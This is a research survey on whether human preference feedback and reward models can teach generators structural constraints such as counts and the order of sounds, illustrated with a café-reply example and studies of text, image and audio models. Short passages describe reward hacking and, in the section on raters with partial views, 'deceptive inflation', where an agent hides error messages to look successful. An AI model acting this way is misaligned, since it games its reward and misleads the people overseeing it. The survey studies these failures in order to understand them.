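# Can preference feedback teach structural constraints that raters rarely check?

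## Preference feedback, reward models and structural constraints

Preference feedback is a way of training generative AI models in which people choose which of two outputs they prefer for the same request, and the model learns to produce more outputs like the ones they chose. Developers use it for text, images and sound. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the method's present form. The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as a natural tone or a pleasing composition. But many requests also contain plainer requirements, such as exactly three objects or rain before thunder. It is much less clear whether comparisons of whole outputs can teach a model to meet these.

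Suppose a café owner asks a language model to answer a customer's review. The reply should thank the customer first, then list exactly three changes the café is planning, and apologise only if the review is negative. This review gives five stars. The model writes two drafts. Draft A is warm and fluent, mentions the customer's remark about the lemon cake, and lists four changes. Draft B is stiff and uses the word "delighted" twice, but it opens with thanks, lists three changes and contains no apology. Someone who reads both quickly will probably prefer A, and may never count the changes.

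### Structural constraints

The owner's request contains three structural constraints. A structural constraint is a requirement on the number, order, position or conditional presence of parts of an output, and an output either meets it or breaks it. A list of four changes breaks the owner's requirement just as a list of nine would, whereas warmth comes in degrees.

Constraints on counting and position fix how many parts there are or where they go, such as three changes or a cup to the left of a plate. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence has to start with the letter g. Ordering constraints fix a sequence, such as thanks before the list, or the sound of rain before the sound of thunder. Conditional constraints make one part depend on something else, as the apology depends on the review. Checking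 that one requires judging both whether the review is negative and whether the reply apologises. Read strictly, the owner's wording only forbids an apology for a positive review, but the owner very likely also means to require one for a negative review.

### From comparisons to a trained generator

Training usually starts from a generator that already handles the task passably. It produces two outputs for a prompt, and a rater picks one. Normally the rater judges which output is better overall and is not asked separately about any requirement. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic that used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the answer to a binary signal before training. He also points out that the chosen output only has to be better than the alternative shown. If both drafts had listed four changes, one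 of them would still have entered the data as the winner.

The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score, which should predict what people prefer. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between their scores:

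P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimizes the loss, which is −log P of the recorded choice.

Suppose the reward model scores draft A at 2.0 and draft B at 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(0.8), about 0.69. If the rater did choose A, the loss is 0.37 and the correction pushes the scores a little further apart. If the rater counted the changes and chose B, the loss is 1.17 and the correction pushes the scores closer together, a little over twice as strongly.

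The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101.2 would give the same 0.69. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So no particular score means "this output meets its constraints".

The difference is also a single number, which different combinations of bonuses and deductions could produce. The 0.8 could be a bonus for A's polish with no deduction for the fourth change, or a bonus of 1.5 less a deduction of 0.7. Only other pairs can separate these two possibilities, ideally pairs that differ in the number of changes but not in polish. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the two images in a typical pair often differ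 in style, visual flaws and faithfulness to the prompt at once, so a reward model can predict the choices well from looks alone. The size of any deduction also depends on how often raters catch the error.

Developers can put the finished reward model to work in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

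average score − β × KL(generator, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. With too little restraint, training tends to end in reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve what the reward was meant to measure. If raters had a weakness for longer replies, for instance, the café's model could raise its score by listing six changes.

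*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The older method it builds on trains a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, a draft might earn a reward of 1 for listing exactly three changes and 0 otherwise. If one of four drafts succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the successful draft's adjusted reward is about +1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, every adjusted reward is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group gives no learning signal apart from the KL penalty. Even a perfectly accurate reward therefore can't train the generator to meet a constraint that none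 of its outputs ever meet.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model and trains the generator on the preferred and rejected outputs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues, who devised it, start from the objective above and work out which reward a given generator would be the best response to. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the answer is

r(A) = β × log(probability of A under the generator / probability of A under the starting model)

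The leftover term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and the formula for r can go straight into the loss. The update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order. The reward model is not a separate object, but anyone can compute its scores from the generator's probabilities.

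The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample n outputs, score them all and keep the best. This method, called best-of-n selection, doesn't change the generator. If one draft in five correctly lists three changes, a batch of eight contains at least one correct draft about 83% of the time. But if the reward model's scores don't depend on the count, the selected draft will be correct only about one time in five, assuming that polish and correct counting are unrelated.

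### Targeted labels, checkers and rubrics

The obvious remedy is to ask raters about the constraint. A targeted label is a judgement on one named requirement, such as whether a reply lists exactly three changes or whether sounds come in the order the prompt gave. The rater looks at the same outputs as before but answers a narrower question.

Some constraints don't need a rater because a checker, meaning a program or detector such as a word counter for text or an object detector for images, can test them directly. GenEval, a test of image generators, uses an object detector to check which objects appear, how many, in what colours and where. For text, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, pair each constraint with a Python verification function and use the result as the reward in GRPO. Their constraints include a maximum number of sentences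 and a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They concede that software cannot easily verify every constraint users think up. In the café's reply, for example, a program can count the changes if they are in a bulleted list, but if they are in a paragraph, something first has to decide what counts as one change.

Checkers can also supply preference data. Lambert describes building a pair for the goldfish poem by prompting a model once with the rule about the letter g and once without it, then marking the poem that follows the rule as the chosen one. The pair has the same format as any other preference pair, but its label records only which poem follows the rule. Pairwise data doesn't have to record an overall preference, although in practice it usually does.

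A rubric, or checklist, falls between a single narrow question and an overall verdict. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and distinguishes three kinds. Holistic rubrics give a single overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes or a no. Structural constraints fit the atomic kind, and "rubric" here means a list of separate yes/no questions about one output. A person or a program can answer the questions, but increasingly a judge model does, meaning a general language, vision or audio model prompted to assess outputs. The argument for splitting up the judgement is that narrow questions are easier to answer. *Compute as Teacher* (2025), for example, contrasts asking whether a response recommends professional consultation with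 asking whether it is good.

To train on a rubric, developers must combine the answers into one number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common method. Each criterion has a weight, positive for desirable features and negative for faults. The reward is the sum of the weights for desirable features that are present and the absolute values of the weights for faults that are absent, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. With invented weights, the two café drafts score as follows.

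| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists exactly three changes | 3 | no | yes |
| Thanks the customer before the list | 2 | yes | yes |
| Sounds warm | 1 | yes | no |
| Apologises although the review is positive | −2 | no | no |
| Reward | | 5/8 | 7/8 |

Draft B now wins, but if the weights for the count and the warmth were swapped, draft A would win by the same margin. So a rubric makes the constraint visible, but enough credit elsewhere can still outweigh a violation. It also depends on accurate answers, and a judge model that miscounts the list will pass draft A. Some questions, like the one about the apology, only make sense given the answer to another.

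### Three links between rater and generator

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of preference training into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy (the generator being trained). Preference training can teach a structural constraint only if the feedback reflects it, the reward model learns it from the feedback, and the policy learns it from the reward model.

The rater has to notice the violation. Even if it is visible on the screen, Casper and colleagues point out that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect as not showing it. A rater may also notice the violation and still prefer the draft that contains it. The recorded overall preference is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers can ask raters specifically about the violation in pairs they have already compared.

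Next, the reward model has to represent the constraint, so that its score falls when an output breaks the constraint but is otherwise unchanged. Careful raters do not guarantee this, because many reward functions can fit the same comparisons. If replies with three changes also happened to be shorter in the data, a preference for short replies would explain the raters' choices just as well. Scoring two outputs that differ only in whether they meet the constraint tests this directly.

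Finally, the generator has to meet the constraint more often after training than before. It can fail to do so even when the reward is accurate, for example when none of its sampled drafts gets the count right, or when the rest of the reward outweighs the count. A checker's verdict can serve directly as the reward, in which case the first two links depend only on whether the checker is right, but the generator still has to improve.

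If the café's model still lists four changes after this training, the raters may not have counted them, the reward model may have learned to favour short replies, or the generator may never have produced a draft with three changes to reinforce. The owner sees the same faulty reply in each case, but the repairs differ. The first calls for asking raters a different question, the second for training the reward model on better-matched pairs, and the third for drawing more samples from the generator or giving it some worked examples. The usual way of evaluating reward models does not help much in telling these causes apart. According to Casper and colleagues, developers mostly judge a reward model indirectly, by training a generator on it and assessing the generator's output, and a poor result could come from either model.

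## What raters record when they give one overall judgement

When a rater picks the café's four-item draft, their choice doesn't show whether they counted the items, so researchers have had to use other evidence to work out what affects overall judgements. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo made an early attempt in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) by collecting overall scores and reports of specific errors for the same texts.

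### Which errors lower an overall score

Four language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Together with the reference texts from the datasets, this made 900 outputs. One group of crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's scope, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, failing formatting or length requirements, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. Raters saw two outputs at a time but scored each one separately rather than choosing between them.

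Hosking and colleagues related the errors to the overall scores using a Lasso regression, a linear model with a penalty that sets weak weights to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how far the overall score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones.

A weight of zero doesn't necessarily mean that raters were indifferent to an error. The error types with zero weight were also the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of outputs. In the most common formulation of the Lasso, with the yes/no ratings left unscaled, the penalty of 0.01 used here would give a weight of zero to an error found in 1% of outputs unless that error lowered the overall score by about a full point out of five.

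Carelessness doesn't explain the small weight for factual errors very well either. Hosking and colleagues mixed in distractors, outputs the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time. But the group checking for specific errors also marked the distractors as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression influenced the answers to the specific questions. If so, even a label for a specific error can partly reflect overall preference.

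In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative outputs, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For the cautious outputs, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. So a confident style went with higher scores and more undetected errors, even though the crowdworkers had been instructed to look facts up.

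The study did not test counting or ordering. The closest error type combines formatting and length requirements, and two of the three kinds of prompt asked only for a summary or for how to do something, which left raters few such requirements to check. The result for facts may not apply to counting or ordering, since counting three items takes a few seconds and checking a fact can require a search. Assertiveness also had no significant effect on reports of formatting errors, and for outputs written without a style instruction, the crowdworkers reported more of these errors than the researchers did (3.2% against none).

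### Asking about structure directly

Direct tests of whether raters notice a wrong count or order during an overall comparison are hard to find. In the closest one, *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images overall and on six attributes. These included compositional correctness, which includes the direction and location of objects, and adherence to the objects in the prompt. The overall rating correlated strongly with composition, aesthetics, style, artifacts and anatomy, but not with object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people.

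A more mundane explanation may be that both images in most pairs contained the right objects, in which case adherence could not have decided many comparisons, however much the raters cared about it. The strong result for composition also needs some caution, because the same raters answered all seven questions. Hosking and colleagues had found that when raters first checked for specific errors, their overall scores followed nearly all of those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Asking about position probably made it count for more, and raters who aren't asked about it might give it less weight.

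People can judge position when asked to. In a separate test on simple images of household objects, Parthasarathy and colleagues' human evaluator was right 99% of the time about whether the image showed the direction in the prompt. Raters also agree closely when asked about the order of sounds, as the next section describes. For text, *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) compared people's judgements with a judge model's, constraint by constraint. On 21 of 486 items, people marked a constraint as violated that the judge model marked as satisfied.

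Some researchers ask raters a narrower question when structure matters. In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025), raters gave an overall preference for general prompts, but for counting prompts they chose the image that better reflected the number of objects. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), annotators judged aesthetics and consistency with the prompt separately. On consistency, the paper's method led three strong rivals by 10 to 11 points more for prompts with three or more relations than for prompts with one, so answers to the narrower question do seem to reflect structure.

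Raters who notice a fault may still not change their verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rating teaching videos saw scores from an AI system, some of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% of cases in which they did so when the AI's score was correct. The parallel is loose because the experts were checking scores, not outputs. If the pattern holds for lists, raters will miss one extra item more often than six.

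The interface in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) suggests a way to tell whether a rater has missed a fault or doesn't mind it. Annotators first record a preference between two responses and mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant. They then see an itemised comparison of the responses and may revise their answers. If a café rater switched drafts after learning that their first choice lists four changes, they had probably overlooked the fourth.

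### What arena votes follow

Voters on public comparison sites have one advantage over crowdworkers because they know what they asked for. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompt, read two anonymous answers, and then vote for one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site has no button for recording the reason for their choice.

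In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tried to recover raters' reasons from seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, and estimated how much each feature changed the predicted win rate with length held constant. In the Chatbot Arena data, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 points higher, and refusals with one 31 points lower.

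Including the prompt did not improve the prediction. This is weak evidence that voters pay little attention to constraints. Only the prompt determines whether three changes is the right number, but Movva and colleagues suspect that answers often reveal the prompt's important details, as a reply headed "Our three changes" would. The method also relied on text embeddings, which may represent counts poorly, and the researchers had removed prompts with objectively correct answers.

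Their distinction between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its voters express is more useful here. If both answers in nearly every pair list three changes, the votes can't show whether anyone cares how many changes an answer lists, however many votes there are.

### How much an occasional check is worth

Some invented numbers help to show how faint the signal from a rarely checked constraint would be. Suppose two drafts differ only in their count. A rater checks the count with probability q and, having checked, always picks the correct draft. Otherwise the rater picks at random. The correct draft then wins with probability

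q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

To reproduce this win rate, a Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of ln((1 + q)/(1 − q)).

| Chance of checking (q) | Correct draft wins | Score gap | Pairs needed to tell this from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.10 | about 1,540 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 0.20 | about 380 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.51 | about 60 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 1.10 | about 15 |

The last column gives the number of pairs at which the expected win rate would just be significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting the effect takes about twice as many pairs, or roughly 780 when q is 0.1.

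If the more polished of two outputs wins 75% of comparisons, its score is 1.10 higher. That is more than five times what a correct count adds to the score if raters check the count one time in ten. A generator trained on these scores is therefore rewarded much more for improving its polish than for getting the count right.

Single features of style usually have smaller effects than that. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After adjusting for other measured features and for which model wrote each answer, they found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary with 17%. As score gaps these are about 0.10 and 0.16, both below the 0.20 for a count that raters check one time in ten. Polish, as used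 here, combines many such features.

Overall judgements are noisy too. In *ATune* (2026), a study of photo retouching, a single rater agreed with the majority of the other raters on only 67.3% of pairs. This kind of noise averages out, and 380 pairs is very few compared with the Compar:IA data. But the calculation needs pairs that differ only in the count, and ordinary preference data contains few of them.

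### When the output that breaks the constraint looks better

Outputs that break a constraint may also appeal more to raters on average. A list with an extra item can seem more thorough, and a reply that exceeds its word limit has room for more detail. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem.

Keep q at 0.1, but now let raters who don't check the count choose by polish, picking the more polished draft 75% of the time. Suppose also that the draft with the wrong count is the more polished one in 70% of pairs. Among raters who don't check, the wrong draft wins

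0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%

of comparisons. The correct draft therefore wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of all comparisons. A reward model that looked only at the count would learn that the wrong number is better, even though every rater who counted chose the right one. In general the sign flips when the wrong draft wins more than 1/(2(1 − q)) of the unchecked comparisons. With q at 0.1 the threshold is about 56%, and with q at 0.25 it is 67%. If raters check at least half the time, the sign can't flip.

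These votes still contain a signal in favour of correct counting. The correct draft wins 77.5% of the time when it is more polished than the other draft and 32.5% when it is less polished. Polish alone would have given 75% and 25%. A Bradley–Terry model with separate terms for counting and polish fits the two observed win rates, with coefficients of 0.25 for a correct count and 0.98 for polish.

On a hopeful reading, the constraint affects votes only weakly, and collecting more votes will eventually reveal its effect. This requires a reward model that measures polish well and enough pairs in which the more polished output is also the correct one. Otherwise, the count will partly stand in for aspects of polish the model doesn't measure, and more votes of the same kind will only narrow the model's estimate around the wrong weight. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature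 that predicts votes whether or not the feature caused them.

Existing data gives some reason to worry about confounding. When Zilinskas and colleagues analysed formatting features together instead of one at a time, the estimated effects of headers and lists each fell by about 60%. They could not tell whether formatting swayed voters or simply accompanied better answers, and concluded that finding out would require an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. In *RSI Arena* (2026), another ranking of language models by human votes, adjusting for style erased the leading model's 93-point lead over the third-placed model.

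Movva and colleagues also give an example of votes teaching the opposite of what developers wanted. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, apparently because voters marked down refusals. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples that showed this pattern most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other tests. This differs from raters missing something, since those voters presumably saw the refusals and disliked them. More votes from the same people would have reinforced the problem, but relabelling a small, well-chosen set of examples largely fixed it.

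Collecting more judgements of each item has a similar limit. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual labellers missed 51.1% of the positive items when only 10% of items were positive, and adding judgements did not reduce the crowd's miss rate. Miss rates fell as positive items became more common. If checking constraints works the same way, raters will overlook a larger share of violations as generators improve and violations become rare.

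The right reading probably depends on the constraint. Breaking a limit on length or number often produces the longer, fuller output that raters tend to like, so confounding seems likely there. For ordering constraints, there is no obvious reason why thunder before rain should sound more polished than rain before thunder, so more votes may help if some raters listen for the order. A later section covers how millions of additional votes affected image models.

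### Raters who see only part of the output

If raters never check a constraint, even unlimited data won't reveal it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop a theory of raters who see only part of what a system did. In their model the rater receives an observation o, forms a belief about what actually happened, and compares the values they expect under that belief:

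P(o over o′) = σ(b × (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Here G is the true value of what the system did, E[G | o] is the value the rater expects after seeing o, and b sets how closely the rater's choices follow the difference in expected value. The developer trains the system as if the rater had seen everything.

Suppose a café rater never counts, and believes that any list headed "Our three changes" has a 90% chance of containing three. The rater gives both drafts the same credit for their count, so the count doesn't affect which one they prefer. Lang and colleagues prove that when a given outcome always produces the same observation, standard training with unlimited comparisons favours whatever looks best to the rater. The calculation with q covers an intermediate case, in which the rater sometimes sees the count and then bases the choice on it.

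They also prove that a system that is optimal by this standard, but not truly optimal, must differ from a truly optimal one in at least one of two ways. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the system more, and it looks better to them. In overjustification, raters underestimate it less, but it achieves less real value. Their examples involve an AI agent installing software. Suppressing error messages so that a failed installation leaves a clean log is deceptive inflation. Printing a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that the installation succeeded, is overjustification. At the café, an example of the first would be a heading that promises three changes above a list of four, and an example of the second would be an unnecessary sentence saying that the reply lists exactly three. The result extends to DPO.

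Telling the training algorithm exactly what raters see and believe may not be enough. Lang and colleagues show that, even with this information, comparisons determine the value function only up to a constant and an "ambiguity", meaning any differences in value that average to zero over the rater's beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two values. In other cases there is no ambiguity. In four small simulations, training that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour three times and standard training never did, although the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

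The theory assumes a single rater with fixed values whose choices follow the formula above. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Applying the theory to structural constraints takes a further step, because any rater who counts can see the fourth change. Casper and colleagues' point that a lack of time or attention can have the same effect as hidden information only partly justifies this step, because a developer can get a rater to count by asking, but asking won't reveal a deleted error message. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgements based on full information, which take more resources to collect, with many based on partial information. For a list of three changes, getting full information takes only a few seconds of counting.

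## The order of sounds in generated audio

Text-to-audio generators turn a written description into a short clip of sound. A request for rain, then thunder, then a barking dog requires the clip to contain all three sounds and play them in that order. Checking the order takes more effort than counting the items in a list, because a listener has to play the whole clip and remember when each sound came. Since early 2024, researchers have asked people directly about the order of sounds and trained generators on their answers.

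### Yes-or-no labels from people

*BATON* (Liao, Han and colleagues, 2024) aimed to correct the audio generator TANGO, which often left sounds out or put them in the wrong order. A language model wrote prompts that combined two or three common sounds, such as rain on a surface, then a helicopter, then an engine starting. TANGO produced five clips for each of 962 prompts. Annotators listened to 2,763 of the clips and marked whether each matched its prompt, but could skip unclear cases.

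In the completeness task, 28.4% of 1,431 clips failed, compared with 59.4% of 1,332 clips in the ordering task. Annotators skipped 15.5% of the completeness clips but only 2.8% of the ordering clips, so they seem to have found order fairly easy to judge when asked about it.

The paper describes its method as learning from human preference, but its raters gave yes-or-no labels for completeness and order instead of choosing the better of two clips. Liao and colleagues used binary labels because these properties are usually either right or wrong, and a yes or no leaves less room for personal taste. Because the raters didn't give overall preferences, the experiment can't show whether those would have taught the generator about order. The order labels are also a little coarser than they look, since a clip with a missing sound presumably fails the ordering task too.

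The reward model takes a prompt and a clip and returns a number r between 0 and 1. Training minimises −log r for clips the annotators accepted and −log(1 − r) for clips they rejected. Because the model learns from single clips rather than comparisons, a value near 1 means that annotators would probably accept the clip, whereas a Bradley–Terry score has no such fixed meaning.

TANGO is a diffusion model, which learns to generate sound by predicting the noise that the developers have added to a clip. Liao and colleagues multiplied the usual training error by the reward:

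loss = r × (error on the new clip)² + 0.5 × (error on an ordinary training clip)²

A clip with a reward of 0.95 counts nineteen times as much as one with a reward of 0.05. The second term keeps the generator close to what it had already learned. A clip with its sounds in the wrong order has little influence on the generator, but the formula does not push the generator away from it.

Forty listeners then rated clips from 1 to 5 for quality and for faithfulness to the prompt. On the ordering task, faithfulness rose from 3.83 to 4.41. Quality rose almost as much, from 4.15 to 4.68, although none of the labels were about quality. The reward model may have favoured cleaner clips, or the listeners' judgement of one attribute may have influenced their rating of the other, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their raters. In either case, the faithfulness ratings reflect more than order, so the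 improvement in order alone could be smaller than the 0.58-point rise in faithfulness.

### A similarity score that barely registers order

The study's automatic measure of faithfulness, the CLAP score, also improved on the ordering task, from 35.9% to 41.9%. CLAP (contrastive language–audio pretraining) uses one network to convert text into a list of numbers and another to do the same for audio. Training moves the lists for a clip and its own caption closer together and mismatched lists further apart. The score is the cosine similarity between the text's list and the clip's, so it measures how well the clip fits the text as a whole.

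*CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models of this kind can tell which of two sounds comes first. Each of the 400 items in its ordering test contains clips with the same two sounds in different arrangements, and captions with almost the same words. To pass an item, a model has to match every clip to the right caption and every caption to the right clip. People passed 87.4% of the items, while a widely used version of CLAP passed 5.5%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

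A result below chance is what one would expect from a model that largely ignores word order. Such a model gives two captions made of the same words almost the same numbers, so the clip that scores higher against one caption usually scores higher against the other, and one of the two matches has to be wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues blame the training data, in which most clips contain only one kind of sound and so have no order to learn. They retrained their own version of CLAP on captions with the order swapped and on clips assembled from separate sounds, which raised its pass rate from 11.5% to 33.9%. The next section covers the same remedy for images, using pairs that differ in one respect.

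The six-point rise in BATON's CLAP score is therefore weak evidence about order. The reward model may have the same weakness, because it starts from CLAP's two networks and adds only a few layers. If the output of those networks contains little information about order, the added layers can learn little about it, however good the labels are. Liao and colleagues report that the reward model's predictions on new clips cluster near 0 and 1, and they take this as a sign of agreement with people, but predictions near 0 or 1 can still be wrong. They also used CLAP scores to show that the labels mattered. Training on the same clips gave a score of 41.9% with the labels and 37.5% without them.

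### Reversed prompts and separated tracks

Labelling clips by hand is slow, so the next projects tried to avoid it. *Tango 2* (Majumder, Hung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Audio-Alpaca, a dataset of 15,025 preference pairs. For 4,752 of the pairs, GPT-4 rewrote a prompt to change the order of events, for example by putting a sewing machine before a man speaking instead of after. TANGO generated one clip from each version, and the clip from the original prompt was labelled as preferred. Some rewrites also replaced a sound, such as the sewing machine with a blender, so not all of these pairs isolate order.

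Nobody checked whether the clips followed their prompts. Suppose TANGO puts two sounds in the requested order 60% of the time (an invented figure) and reverses them otherwise. The preferred clip is then right and the rejected one wrong in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. The labels are reversed in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and both clips have the same order in the other 48%. The right order is still preferred more often than the wrong one, but the labels are very noisy. Majumder and colleagues tried to remove bad pairs by keeping only those in which the preferred clip had a clearly higher CLAP score, but this can't help much with order.

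They then trained TANGO on the pairs using DPO. On a separate test of timing, the ordering error rate fell only from 0.882 to 0.870, and it was 0.88 when they left out the reordered prompts. These high rates probably include clips in which the test failed to find one of the sounds. But for prompts involving a sequence or simultaneous sounds, listeners' ratings of relevance rose from 3.67 to 3.99. People can evidently find clips more faithful even when the order of sounds has hardly improved, which is another reason to be cautious about BATON's faithfulness ratings.

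*T2A-Feedback* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single similarity score with separate scores for whether the sounds occur and whether they come in the right order. A language model first splits the prompt into events, and a separation model extracts a track for each event from the clip. The occurrence score is the lowest CLAP score between any event and its track, so one missing sound lowers it. For the order score, a program finds when each track first becomes loud enough to count as a sound and compares the order of these start times with the order in the prompt.

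Scoring one sound at a time made even CLAP more useful. The researchers added a false event to each caption in the test set of AudioCaps, a standard collection of captioned recordings, and checked whether the true caption scored higher than the altered one. It did in 77.5% of cases with the ordinary CLAP score and 90.9% with the occurrence score.

To test order, they instead reversed the events in the captions. CLAP scored the true caption higher than the reversed one 49.6% of the time for two sounds and 53.7% for three, where guessing would give 50%. The sequence score favoured the true caption 79.1% of the time for two sounds, but only 57.6% for three. Its correlation with people's judgements of order on 100 generated clips was 0.52.

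Wang and colleagues used their scores to rank almost 250,000 clips and trained another generator, Make-an-Audio 2, on the rankings. On 100 long prompts, each describing a short story with four or more sounds, the average sequence score rose from 0.03 to 0.13, whereas training on Audio-Alpaca left it at 0.03. But when two people compared clips made before and after training, they preferred the order of sounds in the later clips about equally often for both datasets, in 62% of cases for the new data and 64% for Audio-Alpaca.

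### Checking each sound and then the order

An audio language model, which accepts sound as well as text, can answer questions about a clip without separating it into tracks. In *TangoFlux*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) considered feedback from such models too noisy for building preference pairs. They instead ranked five clips per prompt by CLAP score and trained on the highest and lowest.

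How researchers question a model makes a large difference to how often it agrees with human annotators. In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) paired clips that BATON's annotators had accepted with clips they had rejected for the same prompt. On three-sound prompts, two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni picked the accepted clip only 50% and 54% of the time when asked which clip was more relevant. When the researchers instead asked whether each clip contained the sounds described, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes", the same two versions picked the accepted clip 69% and 68% of the time. CLAP picked it between 57% and 62% of the time, depending on the version.

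That question still covers the whole prompt at once. *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits it into parts. A judge model first answers yes or no for each sound in the prompt. The share of yes answers is the existence score, so a clip with two of the three sounds in the prompt gets 0.67. The judge then lists the order in which the sounds occur, and a formula compares this with the order in the prompt.

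The formula is Kendall's tau, which Wang and colleagues had also used for their sequence score. It looks at every pair of sounds and asks whether the two come in the same order in both lists:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs

Suppose the prompt asks for rain, thunder and then a dog, but the clip has rain, the dog and then thunder. Rain correctly comes before the other two sounds, but thunder and the dog are swapped. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. With four sounds there are six pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (5 − 1)/6 = 2/3.

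For each prompt, the generator produces several clips. The preferred clip in a pair must contain every sound and have a tau of exactly 1. The rejected clip either has all the sounds but in the wrong order or lacks at least one of them. DPO then trains the generator on these pairs. Tau can measure degrees of error, but this procedure treats order as a structural constraint that a clip either meets or fails, so a clip with one swap can be rejected just as a complete reversal can.

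### How accurate the judge is

Three people checked the judge's answers on 150 clips from several generators. They agreed with the judge 89.8% of the time on whether a sound was present and 93.5% of the time on the order. Their exact agreement with one another was 92% on presence and 95% on order. People asked about the order of sounds evidently give consistent answers, and the judge comes close to matching them.

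The figures for order cover only clips that contain every requested sound, because a missing sound has no place in the sequence. This may well exclude clips in which a sound is faint or hard to recognise, and these could be the hardest to put in order.

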